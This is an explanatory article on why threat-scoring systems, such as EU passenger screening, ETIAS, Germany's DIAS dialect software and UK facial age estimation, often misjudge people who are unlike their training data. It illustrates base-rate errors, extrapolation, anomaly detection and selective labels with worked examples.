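# How AI systems should treat out-of-distribution people who match threat criteria

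## How threat scoring works and who falls outside the data

Threat scoring uses rules, statistical models or similarity searches to pick out, from a large group, people who may be dangerous, dishonest or wanted. Border agencies apply it to air passengers, welfare offices to benefit claims, and police forces to photographs of suspects. Each method compares a person's data with something on file, such as past fraud cases, a list of risk indicators or a gallery of faces, and marks the person if the resemblance is close enough. The rules, scores or similarity thresholds used to decide this are the *threat criteria*. A *match*, or *flag*, occurs when someone meets them, whether or not that person has done anything wrong.

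Some people are *out-of-distribution*, meaning their data is unlike the data used to build the system, usually because their group was rare or absent in it. For them, matching the threat criteria is often much weaker evidence of a threat than it is for everyone else.

### From record to flag

Air passenger screening in the European Union follows the usual steps of threat scoring. Airlines hold a passenger name record for each booking, with the itinerary, payment details, contact details and baggage. Under a 2016 directive, they send these records to a national office, the Passenger Information Unit, a day or two before departure. The unit's software compares every record with police databases and with combinations of risk indicators. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020) on the scheme gives examples such as a ticket from a travel agency that traffickers are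 known to use, or luggage that does not fit the length of the stay. Staff must confirm or discard each match, and only confirmed matches go to the police or customs. Of all passengers in 2019, the software flagged 0.59% and the units passed on details of 0.11%.

A threat-scoring system compares records to produce a score or a list of hits, a threshold turns the score into a flag, and somebody acts on the flag. Systems differ mostly in how they make the comparison. A fraud model may estimate the probability that a benefit claim is fraudulent. A face search compares a photograph with stored faces and returns a list of candidates. The operator can usually set how many top matches the search returns and how similar a stored face must be to make the list, according to Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025).

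A law can specify how people are compared with threat criteria. *The ETIAS Screening Rules and the ETIAS Watchlist*, a chapter of the EU regulation on travel permits for visa-exempt visitors, defines an algorithm that checks each application against risk indicators for security, illegal immigration and epidemics. Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS* describes how a national office must then review any hit by hand. The office must refuse the permit for some kinds of hit and assess the risk itself for the rest. ETIAS is not running yet; Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported an indefinite postponement in August.

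Many systems count how many indicators a person matches, which can flag innocent people far more often than intuition suggests. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, considers a system that watches 1,000 indicators and flags anyone who matches at least 15. If an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each indicator, they match five on average and have about a 0.02% chance of matching 15 or more. In a city of a million innocent people, that produces about 226 false alerts. The chance of matching 15 indicators chosen in advance is only about 3 in 10<sup>35</sup>, but the system flags people who match *any* 15 of the 1,000.

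### Why most flags can be wrong

Four measures are enough to describe how reliable a flag is. The *base rate* is the share of screened people who are real threats. The *false positive rate* is the share of innocent people the system flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged people who are real threats. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the cases that a calibrated system scores at 80% turn out to be real threats.

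People often confuse the false positive rate with precision, or rather with its complement. A false positive rate of 1% sounds as though a flag is wrong one time in a hundred. It could be wrong nine times in ten. If *b* is the base rate, *t* the share of real threats that the system catches and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Suppose an agency screens 100,000 people, of whom 100 are real threats, and its system catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The system correctly flags 90 people and wrongly flags 999, a precision of about 8%. Now suppose 2,000 of the people screened belong to an unfamiliar group with the same base rate as everyone else but a false positive rate of 10%.

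| | Everyone | Unfamiliar group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People screened | 100,000 | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Real threats | 100 | 2 | 98 |
| Right flags | 90 | about 2 | about 88 |
| Wrong flags | 999 | about 200 | about 799 |
| False positive rate | 1% | 10% | 0.8% |
| Precision | 8% | 0.9% | 10% |

The group makes up 2% of the people but 20% of the wrong flags. The overall false positive rate is still 1%, so it doesn't show this disparity.

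The same calculation in odds shows how much weaker a match is as evidence for the unfamiliar group. Before any screening, the odds that a given person is a threat are 1 to 999. For people in general, a threat is 90 times as likely to be flagged as a non-threat (90% against 1%), so a flag raises the odds to about 1 to 11. In the unfamiliar group, a threat is only nine times as likely to be flagged, so a flag raises the odds to about 1 to 111. The scores are also poorly calibrated for this group. If the agency attaches an 8% probability to every flag, that figure is right on average but nine times too high for the group.

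Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about software that detects network intrusions. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) complained that there was still no clear understanding of what a low false alarm rate entails. In *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025) cite an estimate that a passenger system for European air travel with 99.9% accuracy would still produce 500,000 false positives a year. They also surveyed 1,550 Finns and arrived at an acceptable false positive rate of 14.7% for flights. In the example above, that rate would mean flagging nearly 14,700 innocent people to find at most 100 threats. Finns' trust in their police may explain why they would accept such a high rate. Wernick and her co-authors also wonder whether people can account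 for privacy harms that fall on others.

Weaker tests do far worse. *The politics of deceptive borders* (2019) uses a true positive rate of 73.66% and a false positive rate of 24.45% to examine iBorderCtrl, a project for automated lie detection at borders. If 100 in 100,000 travellers lied, a test with those rates would flag about 74 liars and more than 24,000 truthful travellers.

Precision is harder to measure in live systems than in these calculations, because agencies seldom learn, or publish, what happened to the people they flagged. For air passengers, the closest available measure is the share of matches that staff confirm on review. In 2018 the software flagged 0.25% of passengers and reviewers confirmed 0.04%, or roughly one match in six. EDRi, a digital-rights network that opposes the scheme, similarly reports in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest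 court* that the EU Court of Justice noted that five in six flagged people were falsely identified.

But a confirmed match is not necessarily a terrorist or a smuggler, so true precision is probably lower than one in six. Figures from the Austrian authorities, quoted by EDRi, also suggest lower precision. Between February and mid-May 2019, Austria's unit received 7,633,867 records and got about 490 hits a day, but confirmed only 51 matches in the whole period, or about one in a thousand hits. Differences between Austrian passengers and others can't explain so large a gap. More likely, "confirmed" means different things in the two counts.

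A group can have a high false positive rate without being unfamiliar to the system. Pollanen gives the example of two neighbourhoods of 100,000 innocent people, scored against the same threshold. Residents of the heavily watched neighbourhood are four times as likely to match any given indicator, and they receive about 32,300 false alerts, compared with 1,400 in the other. The system holds too much data on these residents, which is not the problem unfamiliar people have.

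### Three ways of falling outside the data

How reliable a statistical model is depends on what was in its training set. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrates this with a model that has learned a wave-shaped curve from points in one stretch of it. The model's predictions are good inside that stretch and wrong outside it, where the best one can hope for is that its uncertainty estimate increases. He adds that most models in practical use cannot do even that.

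*Out-of-distribution* describes an input from a different distribution than the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such inputs from outliers and from cases where the model is uncertain. An outlier is unusual but may come from the population the model learned from, such as a local man who flies one way with a cello at an hour's notice. A model can also be uncertain about a familiar kind of case because the evidence is mixed. A person from an unfamiliar population may fit neither description, since the software may treat her record as ordinary and give it a confident score.

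In screening, unfamiliarity comes in at least three forms, and they call for different remedies.

**The group is missing from the training data.** A fraud model that has seen few or no claims from recent refugees has had little chance to learn what an honest claim from a refugee looks like. Each claim is either honest or not, and the model could in principle classify it correctly. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use the term *attribute imbalance* when a group is rare in the training data and *attribute generalization* when it is wholly absent. They regard absence as the harder problem and a very common one. In one of their medical datasets, with 167,093 chest X-rays for training, the largest subgroup had 51,606 images and the smallest had 506. They tried 20 training methods on 12 datasets, training more than 10,000 models in all, and found that existing methods helped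 with some types of shift and not with others. An agency therefore cannot count on better training to close the gap. The next section discusses why the errors so often take the form of *high* threat scores.

**The right answer is missing from the list.** A *closed-set classifier* must choose from a fixed set of answers even when none of them is right. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that sorts pictures into cats and dogs and then receives an airplane. The model cannot label the airplane correctly, but it may still be confident if the airplane shares a feature that separates cats from dogs. Hand-written criteria can have the same defect. One of the indicators that national authorities reported to the European Commission is a route longer and more expensive than a business traveller or tourist would choose. This makes sense if innocent passengers travel for business or tourism.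 A woman who breaks her journey to collect an elderly aunt is doing neither. The indicator has no category for her, and more records of business travellers and tourists would not create one.

**The person is missing from the database.** The software may process the face or fingerprint well, but the person has no entry in the database it searches. The US standards institute NIST calls this a *non-mated* search, and the share of such searches that return anyone is the false positive identification rate. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* that every candidate returned is then a false identification, which at worst can lead to a wrongful arrest. An investigator with a still from a security camera cannot know beforehand whether the subject is in the database. If the search always returns its ten best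 matches, with no minimum similarity, it will return ten even for a stranger. A similarity threshold excludes some of these false matches but also misses some people who are in the database. A larger database is also more likely to contain someone who looks like the stranger.

One person can be unfamiliar in all three ways at once. A traveller from a country that the training photographs barely cover might also have no entry in the gallery and be on a kind of journey that the indicators don't account for. It still matters which of these caused the flag, because more varied training data might fix the first problem but wouldn't help with a search that always returns a candidate, even for someone who isn't in the gallery.

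### The culprit who looks ordinary

Security officials can reply that unfamiliarity is suspicious. The Commission's document says that passenger data can flag people whose travel is "atypical" for further assessment, and criminals do behave oddly. The technical vocabulary doesn't separate deliberate deception from harmless difference either. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, lists adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead a model, as one kind of distribution shift, alongside innocent changes of style or setting.

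Yet a disguised culprit and an unfamiliar innocent lead to opposite errors. The culprit imitates normal behavior, and if the disguise works, the system gives them a low score and misses them. The innocent newcomer doesn't try to resemble anyone, so the system may raise a false alarm. An agency that treats unfamiliarity as a threat will flag newcomers and let good imitators through.

The reply has some merit because disguises can fail. In one of the Commission's cases, convicted sex offenders who needed permission to travel declared a suspicious number of trips to Dubai, but their booking records showed onward flights to places they would not have been allowed to visit. The same employee of one travel agency handled all the bookings. The offenders were exposed by the mismatch between the travel they declared and the travel they booked, and someone whose travel is merely unusual shows no such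 mismatch.

### What the system can do with such a person

When a system processes the record of an unfamiliar person, it can *judge*, issuing a score as it would for anybody. This is the default, and it is sometimes right. For example, a passport number on a list of stolen documents is good evidence whatever group its bearer belongs to. The system can also *abstain*, giving no judgement, or *defer*, passing the case to a human or another decision-maker who may have better information. A match can also lead to *escalation*, the choice of a next step, which may be anything from a request for one more document to detention.

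These options can be combined, and abstention by itself does little to settle how people are treated. Suppose the agency in the worked example abstains on the whole unfamiliar group. Its *coverage*, the share of cases on which the system gives a judgement, drops to 98%. The system makes about 200 fewer wrong flags and about two fewer right ones, and precision among the people it still judges rises from 8% to 10%. But 2,000 travellers now have no score. If the officers let them all through, they let through two real threats. If they treat "no judgement" as grounds for a search, they search all 2,000, while the original flags would have singled out about 202.

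## Why models give unfamiliar people high threat scores

Threat models often score people from unfamiliar groups too high, although a lack of data about a group could just as easily make the scores too low. Some models extend a trend past the data that supports it, and anomaly detectors treat rarity itself as a sign of risk. Agencies also tend to train models on the people they chose to investigate, who already seemed suspicious.

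### Extending a trend past the data

Take an invented fraud score for benefit claims. It uses the number of times a claimant changed address in the past year, *a*, and the number of records missing from the file, *m*, such as payslips or certificates. The model computes

*z* = −3 + 0.9*a* + 0.5*m*

and turns *z* into a probability of fraud, 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>). This is logistic regression, a standard way to build such a score. The agency fitted the formula to past claimants with 0 to 3 address changes and 0 to 2 missing records.

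| Claimant | Address changes | Missing records | *z* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical claimant | 1 | 1 | −1.6 | 17% |
| Most extreme past claimant | 3 | 2 | 0.7 | 67% |
| Newly resettled refugee | 5 | 8 | 5.5 | 99.6% |

The refugee has passed through a reception centre and several temporary flats, and most of her papers are in the country she fled. The formula cannot account for this. Each address change multiplies the odds of fraud by about 2.5 and each missing record by about 1.6, with no upper limit, so her eight missing records alone multiply the odds by 55. Nobody in the training data could score above 67%, so the agency has never been able to check whether a score of 99.6% is right.

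The trend may well be real within the range of the agency's past claimants. A local claimant who can't produce two payslips may be hiding a job. But the data doesn't show whether risk keeps rising beyond that range. A formula in which risk levels off at three address changes and two missing records would fit the past claimants exactly as well, and would give the refugee 67%. A formula in which risk falls again beyond five missing records, because people with that many have usually fled a war, would also fit as well, and might give her 5%. Her score of 99.6% comes from the agency's choice of a straight line. A decision tree, which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no cut-offs, puts everyone beyond the last cut-off in the same branch. It would therefore behave more like the formula that levels off, and her score would still be high.

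Many neural networks have the same weakness. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from a very common component, the ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions and applies a linear formula in each. If you multiply all the values in a record by two, then three, and so on, the record eventually enters an outer region and stays there. From then on, the network's score for each possible answer changes at a constant rate. Hein and colleagues proved that, for almost every starting record, one answer's score pulls further ahead of the others and its probability approaches 100%, unless two answers have exactly the same formula in that region. Rescaling the probabilities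 afterwards doesn't solve the problem. Letting the network decline to answer when its confidence is low doesn't either, because the network is highly confident about these records.

The proof shows only that the model will be confident in *some* answer, which could just as well be "honest". The refugee's score goes up because both indicators count against her and she has more of each. A model that treated a large number of bank accounts as suspicious would give her a low score if she had none. Whether unfamiliar people get high scores therefore depends on the indicators, and agencies often choose signs of instability and missing paperwork, which displacement produces as readily as fraud does. The proof also assumes that inputs can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to photographs, whose pixel values are bounded.

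There is evidence of the opposite behavior for images and text. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets, using unfamiliar inputs such as blurred or noisy pictures, or sketches for networks trained on photographs. As the inputs became less familiar, the predictions drifted towards a constant, often close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess is the mix of answers in its training data. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, which left the network's built-in constants to determine the output. If a fraud model behaved this way and 1% of the claims in its training data were fraudulent, its score for an unfamiliar person would drift towards 1%.

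This is good news for some systems, but Kang and colleagues found exceptions, such as inputs altered to deceive the network, and they cannot yet say exactly when the drift occurs. They also studied inputs with very many dimensions, so their findings may not apply to a benefit score with a dozen fields, which looks more like the refugee example.

### Treating rarity as risk

An anomaly detector, or outlier detector, needs no record of past fraud. It receives a set of records and ranks them by how unusual they are, and investigators start at the top. One of the most popular is the *isolation forest*, which measures how easily random cuts separate a person from everyone else:

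1. Pick a field at random, such as income or months of address history.
2. Pick a random cut-off between the lowest and highest values in that field, and split the people into two sets.
3. Split each set again in the same way until everyone is alone.
4. Repeat the whole process to build many "trees", and average the number of cuts it took to isolate each person.

The anomaly score is 2<sup>−*h*/*c*</sup>, where *h* is a person's average number of cuts and *c* is a constant set by the sample size. A person with fewer cuts gets a higher score.

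*Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives an exact formula for the expected number of cuts when there is only one field, so a small case can be worked out by hand. Suppose nine claimants have 100, 110, 120 and so on up to 180 months of address history, and a newcomer has 10. The first cut has a 53% chance of falling in the gap between her and the rest, which would isolate her at once. She needs 1.6 cuts on average, compared with 4.9 for the claimant in the middle of the settled group. Her anomaly score is about 0.75, and that claimant's is about 0.42.

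If two more newcomers are added, with 20 and 30 months, the three newcomers need 2.9, 3.5 and 3.2 cuts, while the claimant with 180 months needs 3.3. The original newcomer's score drops from 0.75 to 0.62 because the data now includes people like her, although her own record hasn't changed. Zheng and colleagues proved more generally that for the forest to pick out a whole cluster at the edge of the data, the gap between the cluster and everyone else must grow roughly with the square of the cluster's size. People in small groups are therefore the most likely to be given high scores.

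Such a tool can be useful because fraud is rare and a new kind of fraud will not resemble the old ones, so checking odd records can find more of it than checking random ones. The statistician Hawkins's classic definition describes an outlier as a data point that deviates so much from the others that it arouses suspicion of having been "generated by a different mechanism". For a newcomer's record, that mechanism is often migration, so the record can be an outlier without any fraud.

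Computer scientists began to treat this as a fairness problem around 2020. *A Framework for Determining the Fairness of Outlier Detection* (Davidson and Ravi, 2020) proposed a test that searches for a combination of protected traits, such as sex and marital status, that separates the flagged people from the rest. In its example of eight people, a detector flags two married men and two unmarried women, and clears two unmarried men and two married women. Because the detector flags half of each sex and half of each marital status, an audit of one trait at a time would miss that it flags every married man and every unmarried woman.

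Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2020), in *FairOD*, argued that detectors confuse statistical minorities with social ones. In their simulation, two groups started out equal in size. As one became relatively smaller, its members received higher anomaly scores and were flagged at a higher rate. They built a detector designed to flag the same proportion of each group. An agency could meet that goal by flagging people at random, so FairOD is also designed to keep the order in which an ordinary detector ranks people within each group. This assumes that the ordinary detector ranks members of the small group correctly among themselves, which is doubtful if it mostly measures how unusual they are.

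Later work found that the problem depends on more than group size. Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, simulated two groups of 1,000 people with the same base rate and then removed up to 80% of one group at random. The isolation forest flagged the smaller group far more often, with a higher false positive rate and lower precision, even though it had no field for group membership. The local outlier factor, which compares each person only with their nearest neighbors, flagged the smaller group less often. FairOD performed well with unequal group sizes but badly when some members of the disadvantaged group had misreported their group, as people who fear discrimination may do.

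Ding and colleagues also showed mathematically that an isolation forest can be unfair to one of two equally large groups if that group's members differ more from one another. This matters for a category such as "refugees", which may include both a surgeon from Aleppo and a teenage farmhand from Eritrea.

Making a detector fair to each group separately can make it less fair to people who belong to several, and that unfairness is harder to see. Davidson and Ravi (2025), in *Searching for Unfairness in Algorithms’ Outputs*, audited a detector designed to be fair, using 50,000 photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes. It treated each group acceptably, but compared with the ordinary version, unfairness to combinations of two attributes rose from 39% to 48%, and to combinations of three from 49% to 64%. Some of the attributes, such as wearing glasses, have nothing to do with discrimination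 law, so the figures don't measure harm to protected groups.

### Learning only from people someone investigated

Training a fraud model on past cases requires knowing which claims were honest, but an agency usually knows this only for the claims it checked. Statisticians call this the problem of *selective labels*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether he would have come back for his trial, so the data for a bail risk score lacks outcomes for the people judges thought too risky to release. In medicine, *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) uses the term "disparate censorship" for when doctors test one group of patients less often than another, which leaves more outcomes unknown in the group tested less.

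Suppose members of an unfamiliar group file 500 claims, of which 10 (2%) are fraudulent. Investigators have few contacts in the community and check only ten claims, each after a tip-off. Six turn out to be fraudulent. The training data includes only the checked claims, so the group's fraud rate in the data is 60%, or 30 times the true rate. Because the model never learns from the 486 honest claims that nobody checked, it can give the group higher scores.

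Testing the model on past cases won't expose the mistake. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system comes from the decision process that system is meant to improve. If the model gave all 500 claims a score of 60%, it would look perfectly calibrated on the ten that investigators checked.

The finding from Kang and colleagues is also less reassuring when labels are selective. Suppose an agency investigates only some claims, and 30% of those are fraudulent. A network trained on the investigated claims would default to a 30% fraud probability for an unfamiliar person, even if only 1% of all claims were fraudulent.

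Whether a model overestimates or underestimates a group's threat depends on how investigators chose their cases and what the agency does with the cases they didn't choose. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) analyzes this for police searches. If officers search one group on weak grounds, they find contraband on a smaller share of those they search, so an algorithm trained only on searches will rate that group as *less* risky, reversing the officers' bias. By the same logic, a group they seldom search, and only on strong grounds, will look more dangerous than it is.

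The reversal can disappear if the agency assumes that everyone it did not search was innocent. In the example above, that assumption gives the unfamiliar group a fraud rate of 6 in 500, or 1.2%, which is too low. Heavily checked groups then look worse by comparison, which can start feedback loops in policing. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) similarly found in experiments that wrong labels hurt a disadvantaged group when they inflated its apparent fraud rate, but could make results fairer when they lowered that rate.

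Sometimes acting on a flag prevents anyone from learning whether it was correct. A company that blocks a payment as fraudulent, for example, never finds out whether it was. If the company then records the payment as fraud, an innocent customer becomes an example of a fraudster in the next round of training. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) simulated such a system over time. False positive rates differed only slightly between groups at first, but the wrong labels then made the unfairness worse. Leaving blocked cases out of the training data is also risky. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is trained only on outcomes for people it accepts, all of whom have the same outcome. Retraining pushes the model to the most extreme setting available because the training data never includes a contrary example.

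### What the usual remedies can fix

Agencies that find such errors often collect more data, give some records extra weight in training, or delete sensitive fields such as nationality. How much these steps help depends on what causes the high scores.

| | Extrapolation | Rarity as risk | Selective labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data | Helps if it covers people like the one misjudged | Helps if the group grows and is not too varied | Helps if the agency checks people at random |
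| Reweighting | No help where there are no records | Can offset small numbers, but not variety | Helps only under strict conditions |
| Dropping sensitive fields | No help if the score never used them | Little help, because other fields reveal the group | Doesn't supply the missing outcomes |

Records of a few hundred resettled families with known outcomes might completely change the refugee's score, while another 100,000 ordinary claimants would leave it about the same. Extra records help an anomaly detector only if they make the group less rare, and an agency that already holds data on the whole population has no more members of a minority to add. When the problem is selective labels, the benefit of new data depends on how the agency picks cases to check. If it checked 100 of the 500 claims at random, it would find about two frauds and 98 honest claims, which would give the model the examples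 it lacks. The honest people would face a check they did nothing to prompt, so the check should be light.

More data can also mean more fields on each person. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* argues that an extra field can do harm, contrary to the widespread view that it is useful at best and harmless at worst. The danger is clear when the recorded outcome is a poor stand-in for the real one. For example, if the files record fraud only when an investigator found it, a field that predicts where investigators look will seem to predict fraud itself.

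Reweighting makes rare records count for more, so it can't help when there are none, and no past claimant had eight missing records. It has more promise against selective labels. If one claim in 50 was checked, each checked claim can be counted 50 times. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out conditions under which corrections of this general kind give a definite answer. The data must include the reasons for a check, so that among people with the same recorded details, those who were checked are no more likely to be guilty than the rest. Every kind of person must also have had some chance of being checked. The tip-offs break the first condition. Counting each of the six frauds 50 times gives 300 frauds among 500 claims, so the estimate is still 60%.

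Deleting sensitive fields is the weakest of these remedies. The refugee's score was calculated without a nationality field. Shekhar and colleagues note that a detector can pick up ethnicity from other fields, such as a postal code, and each additional field like this gives a minority one more way to stand out. Their own detector uses the sensitive field during training to even out the flag rates, but not when scoring people. An agency that doesn't record the field anywhere can't do this, and it will also struggle to find out whether its false positive rate is 1% for most people and 10% for a few.

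## Border screening: origin, age and identity claims

People who reach a border without papers often cannot prove where they come from or how old they are. Germany already uses software to check claims of origin against a person's voice, and the United Kingdom plans to check claims of age against the face. In both systems, a person counts as a match when the result contradicts the claim. For example, the software might label a woman who says she is Syrian as a speaker of Iraqi Arabic, or estimate that a boy who says he is 16 is 21.

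### Germany's dialect software

Germany's asylum office, BAMF, has used the Dialect Identification Assistance System (DIAS) since 2017. Staff turn to it when an applicant over 14 has no identity documents, or has documents that look forged or illegally obtained. Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. An official calls an in-house number, and the applicant spends two to three minutes describing a picture over the phone in their mother tongue.
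2. The software compares the sounds and syntax of the recording with a statistical model of each dialect on its list. The list has five kinds of Arabic (Maghrebi, Levantine, Egyptian, Iraqi and Gulf), plus Dari and Farsi.
3. The software returns probabilities, such as 85% Gulf, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi.
4. The official checks whether people speak the likeliest dialect in the place the applicant claims to come from. If they don't, the interviewer at the asylum hearing can question the applicant more closely.

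The probabilities in that example add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for "none of these". Suppose the software scores how well each dialect's model fits a recording, then divides each score by the total. A woman from Damascus scores 850 for Levantine, 100 for Iraqi and 50 for Gulf. A man from Mosul, in northern Iraq, speaks a local dialect unlike Baghdad's, and the training data has hardly any of it. No model fits him well, so he scores 8.5, 1 and 0.5. The software reports 85% Levantine for both of them. Dividing by the total hides how badly every model fits him, and his true claim to be Iraqi looks false. BAMF says it uses DIAS only for people who speak a dialect on the list, but that rule wouldn't protect him, because Iraqi is on the list.

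Dialect software can also mislead when it classifies speech correctly. People around Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria speak an Arabic closer to Iraqi than to the speech of Damascus. If the software labels a woman from there as Iraqi, it has classified her speech reasonably well, and the mistake is to infer her nationality from that label. Relabelling her dialect as Syrian would mislabel Iraqis across the border who speak the same way. Migration further weakens the link between dialect and nationality, since an Afghan who grew up in Iran may speak Persian that sounds Iranian.

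Mark Liberman directs the Linguistic Data Consortium, which provides most of BAMF's training recordings. In AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF’s controversial dialect recognition software*, he called drawing clear lines between spoken Iranian Persian, Dari and Pashto "probably pretty much hopeless", though he added that he is no expert on these languages. BAMF added Pashto to the software in July 2022 and dropped it in April 2023. Pashto should be easier to identify than Iranian Persian and Dari, which the software still covers, because it is a separate language and they are both varieties of Persian.

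Using DIAS only in doubtful cases selects for the people it handles worst. Verfassungsblog points out that officials would not need DIAS if an applicant's dialect were clear from the outset. Suppose DIAS correctly labels 90% of people with a clear dialect and 40% of people with a mixed or minority one. In a test sample where one person in ten belongs to the second group, it would be right 85% of the time. If half the people in doubtful cases belong to the second group, it would be right only 65% of the time.

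BAMF's own figure is a recognition rate of "up to 85%". That is a ceiling, and it leaves open which dialects reach it and how the rest do. It also measures how often DIAS recognizes a dialect, when an official needs to know how often a contradiction exposes a false claim. Suppose 1,000 applicants go through DIAS, 100 of them are lying about their origin, and DIAS contradicts 90 of the liars. If every wrong label also contradicts an honest applicant, the results depend heavily on the recognition rate:

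| | 85% recognition | 65% recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Liars contradicted | 90 | 90 |
| Honest applicants contradicted | 135 | 315 |
| Share of contradictions that are wrong | 60% | 78% |

BAMF could reply that people with suspicious papers lie more often than that. If half of the 1,000 were lying and DIAS still caught 90% of them, the share of wrong contradictions would fall to 14% and 28%. Nobody can tell from the recognition rate which of these is closest to the truth. A university in Nuremberg evaluated DIAS in 2024, but the results are still unpublished. BAMF last properly checked the quality of its training data in 2023.

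BAMF stresses that DIAS only assists its staff, who weigh several sources of information. But dialect is often the only reliable information about origin apart from the applicant's own account, so in many cases staff have little to weigh the software's result against. BAMF cannot say precisely how much that result counts in the final decision. Applicants can dispute it at the hearing, but they cannot examine how the software reached it. Germany is still the only country that uses such a system, although AlgorithmWatch lists seven other countries, including Austria, Sweden and Greece, as partners in a pilot project.

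### How British officers judge age without software

When someone arrives in the UK without documents and says they are a child, immigration officers may have to make an initial decision about their age. They can treat the person as an adult only if two officers independently conclude that the person's appearance and demeanour very strongly suggest that they are "significantly over 18". If they doubt the person's claim but don't reach that conclusion, they defer the decision to a local authority, where social workers often make a fuller assessment, and treat the person as a child in the meantime.

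A wrong decision in either direction can do serious harm. A child classed as an adult may have to share a bedroom with adult strangers, and may be detained. The child also loses safeguards such as having a responsible adult present at the asylum interview. There is no right of appeal, only judicial review (Jha, 2026, *Classified Before Heard*). An adult classed as a child may end up in a school or a children's home.

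Officers make many mistakes without any software. Between July and December 2025 they assessed 1,885 people as adults, according to Biometric Update's *UK migrant age assessment errors intensify debate over biometric age estimation*. Later assessments found that 326 of them, or 17%, were children, and another 377 were still waiting for a decision. If all 377 are found to be children, the share will rise to 37%. The error rate looks far higher in a sample of decisions from 2023–24 that the Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration reviewed. Jha reports that local authorities later decided the cases of 29 people in the sample whom officers had treated as adults, and found that 22 were children.

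Selective labels partly explain the gap between 17% and 76%. The lower figure counts as adults everyone who never had a second assessment, while the higher one covers only people whose cases reached a local authority, often because somebody disputed the first decision. The true error rate in a given period probably lies between figures calculated in these two ways. The later assessors can also be wrong, since they have no birth certificate either.

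### The case for estimating age from a photograph

The UK Home Office is testing facial age estimation in 2026 and plans to use it at the border from 2027. The software learns from photographs of people of known age, then estimates the age of a new face. DIAS chooses from a short list of answers, but this software gives a number, so everyone has an answer that could fit them. It can still be wrong about people unlike those in the photographs it learned from.

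The UK Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026) presents the software as a way for officers to test their own judgement of a person's age. The officer would still decide, and would not use the software if satisfied that the person was a child. The method takes seconds, and the department expects it to cost a fraction as much as bone X-rays or MRI scans. It is also repeatable, which matters because the Chief Inspector found officers' decisions inconsistent.

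The department acknowledges that even the best systems have an error of about 2.5 years at ages 16 to 18, and that accuracy varies with ethnicity, sex and image quality. Repeatability also has a drawback, because an algorithm that overestimates the age of one group will do so at every border post. When two officers make different mistakes, a second opinion can catch some of them.

### What the leaked test and the NIST data show

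Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, obtained an internal Home Office report from April 2025 on a test of seven algorithms with 2.5 million images. Most were visa and residence permit photographs, and a smaller number showed asylum seekers. Only around 500 people had photographs taken when officials first met them, which is when officers usually question someone's age. The report described the quality of these photographs as "routinely worse" than that of photographs taken of the same people months later.

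The report mostly discusses the algorithm that performed best, and Lighthouse Reports could not establish who made it. On average, it estimated 17-year-olds to be over 18. Its average error for men from Sub-Saharan Africa was double that for other groups, and for girls from the region it was 4.6 years. Because the algorithm tended to overestimate minors' ages, it could well put a 14-year-old girl from the region over 18, although the average error alone doesn't show whether estimates were too high or too low. People from Sub-Saharan Africa were also the largest group whose ages officials questioned in 2025.

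The Home Office testers suspected that trauma and hard travel make people look older, but they couldn't separate this from the effect of poor photographs. EIN's *Report warns of risks in using AI facial age estimation* summarizes a June warning from a coalition of children's charities that undernutrition, illness and chronic stress can change how a teenager looks, and that developers are unlikely to have tested their systems on comparable young people. Eritrean teenagers who have just crossed the Sahara and the Channel could therefore be out of distribution even for a system trained on many photographs of Eritreans their age.

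In May 2026 the Home Office named the German company Cognitec as its supplier. Lighthouse Reports analyzed NIST's tests of an age-estimation algorithm that Cognitec had submitted the month before. The algorithm classed more than a third of 16-year-olds as adults when given well-lit immigration office photographs with plain backgrounds, and more than two thirds when given hurried webcam pictures from the US border. Across all of NIST's datasets, it classed more than half of West African 16-year-olds as adults, but less than a quarter of Eastern Europeans of the same age. Europeans made up less than 2% of the asylum seekers whose ages British officials assessed in 2025.

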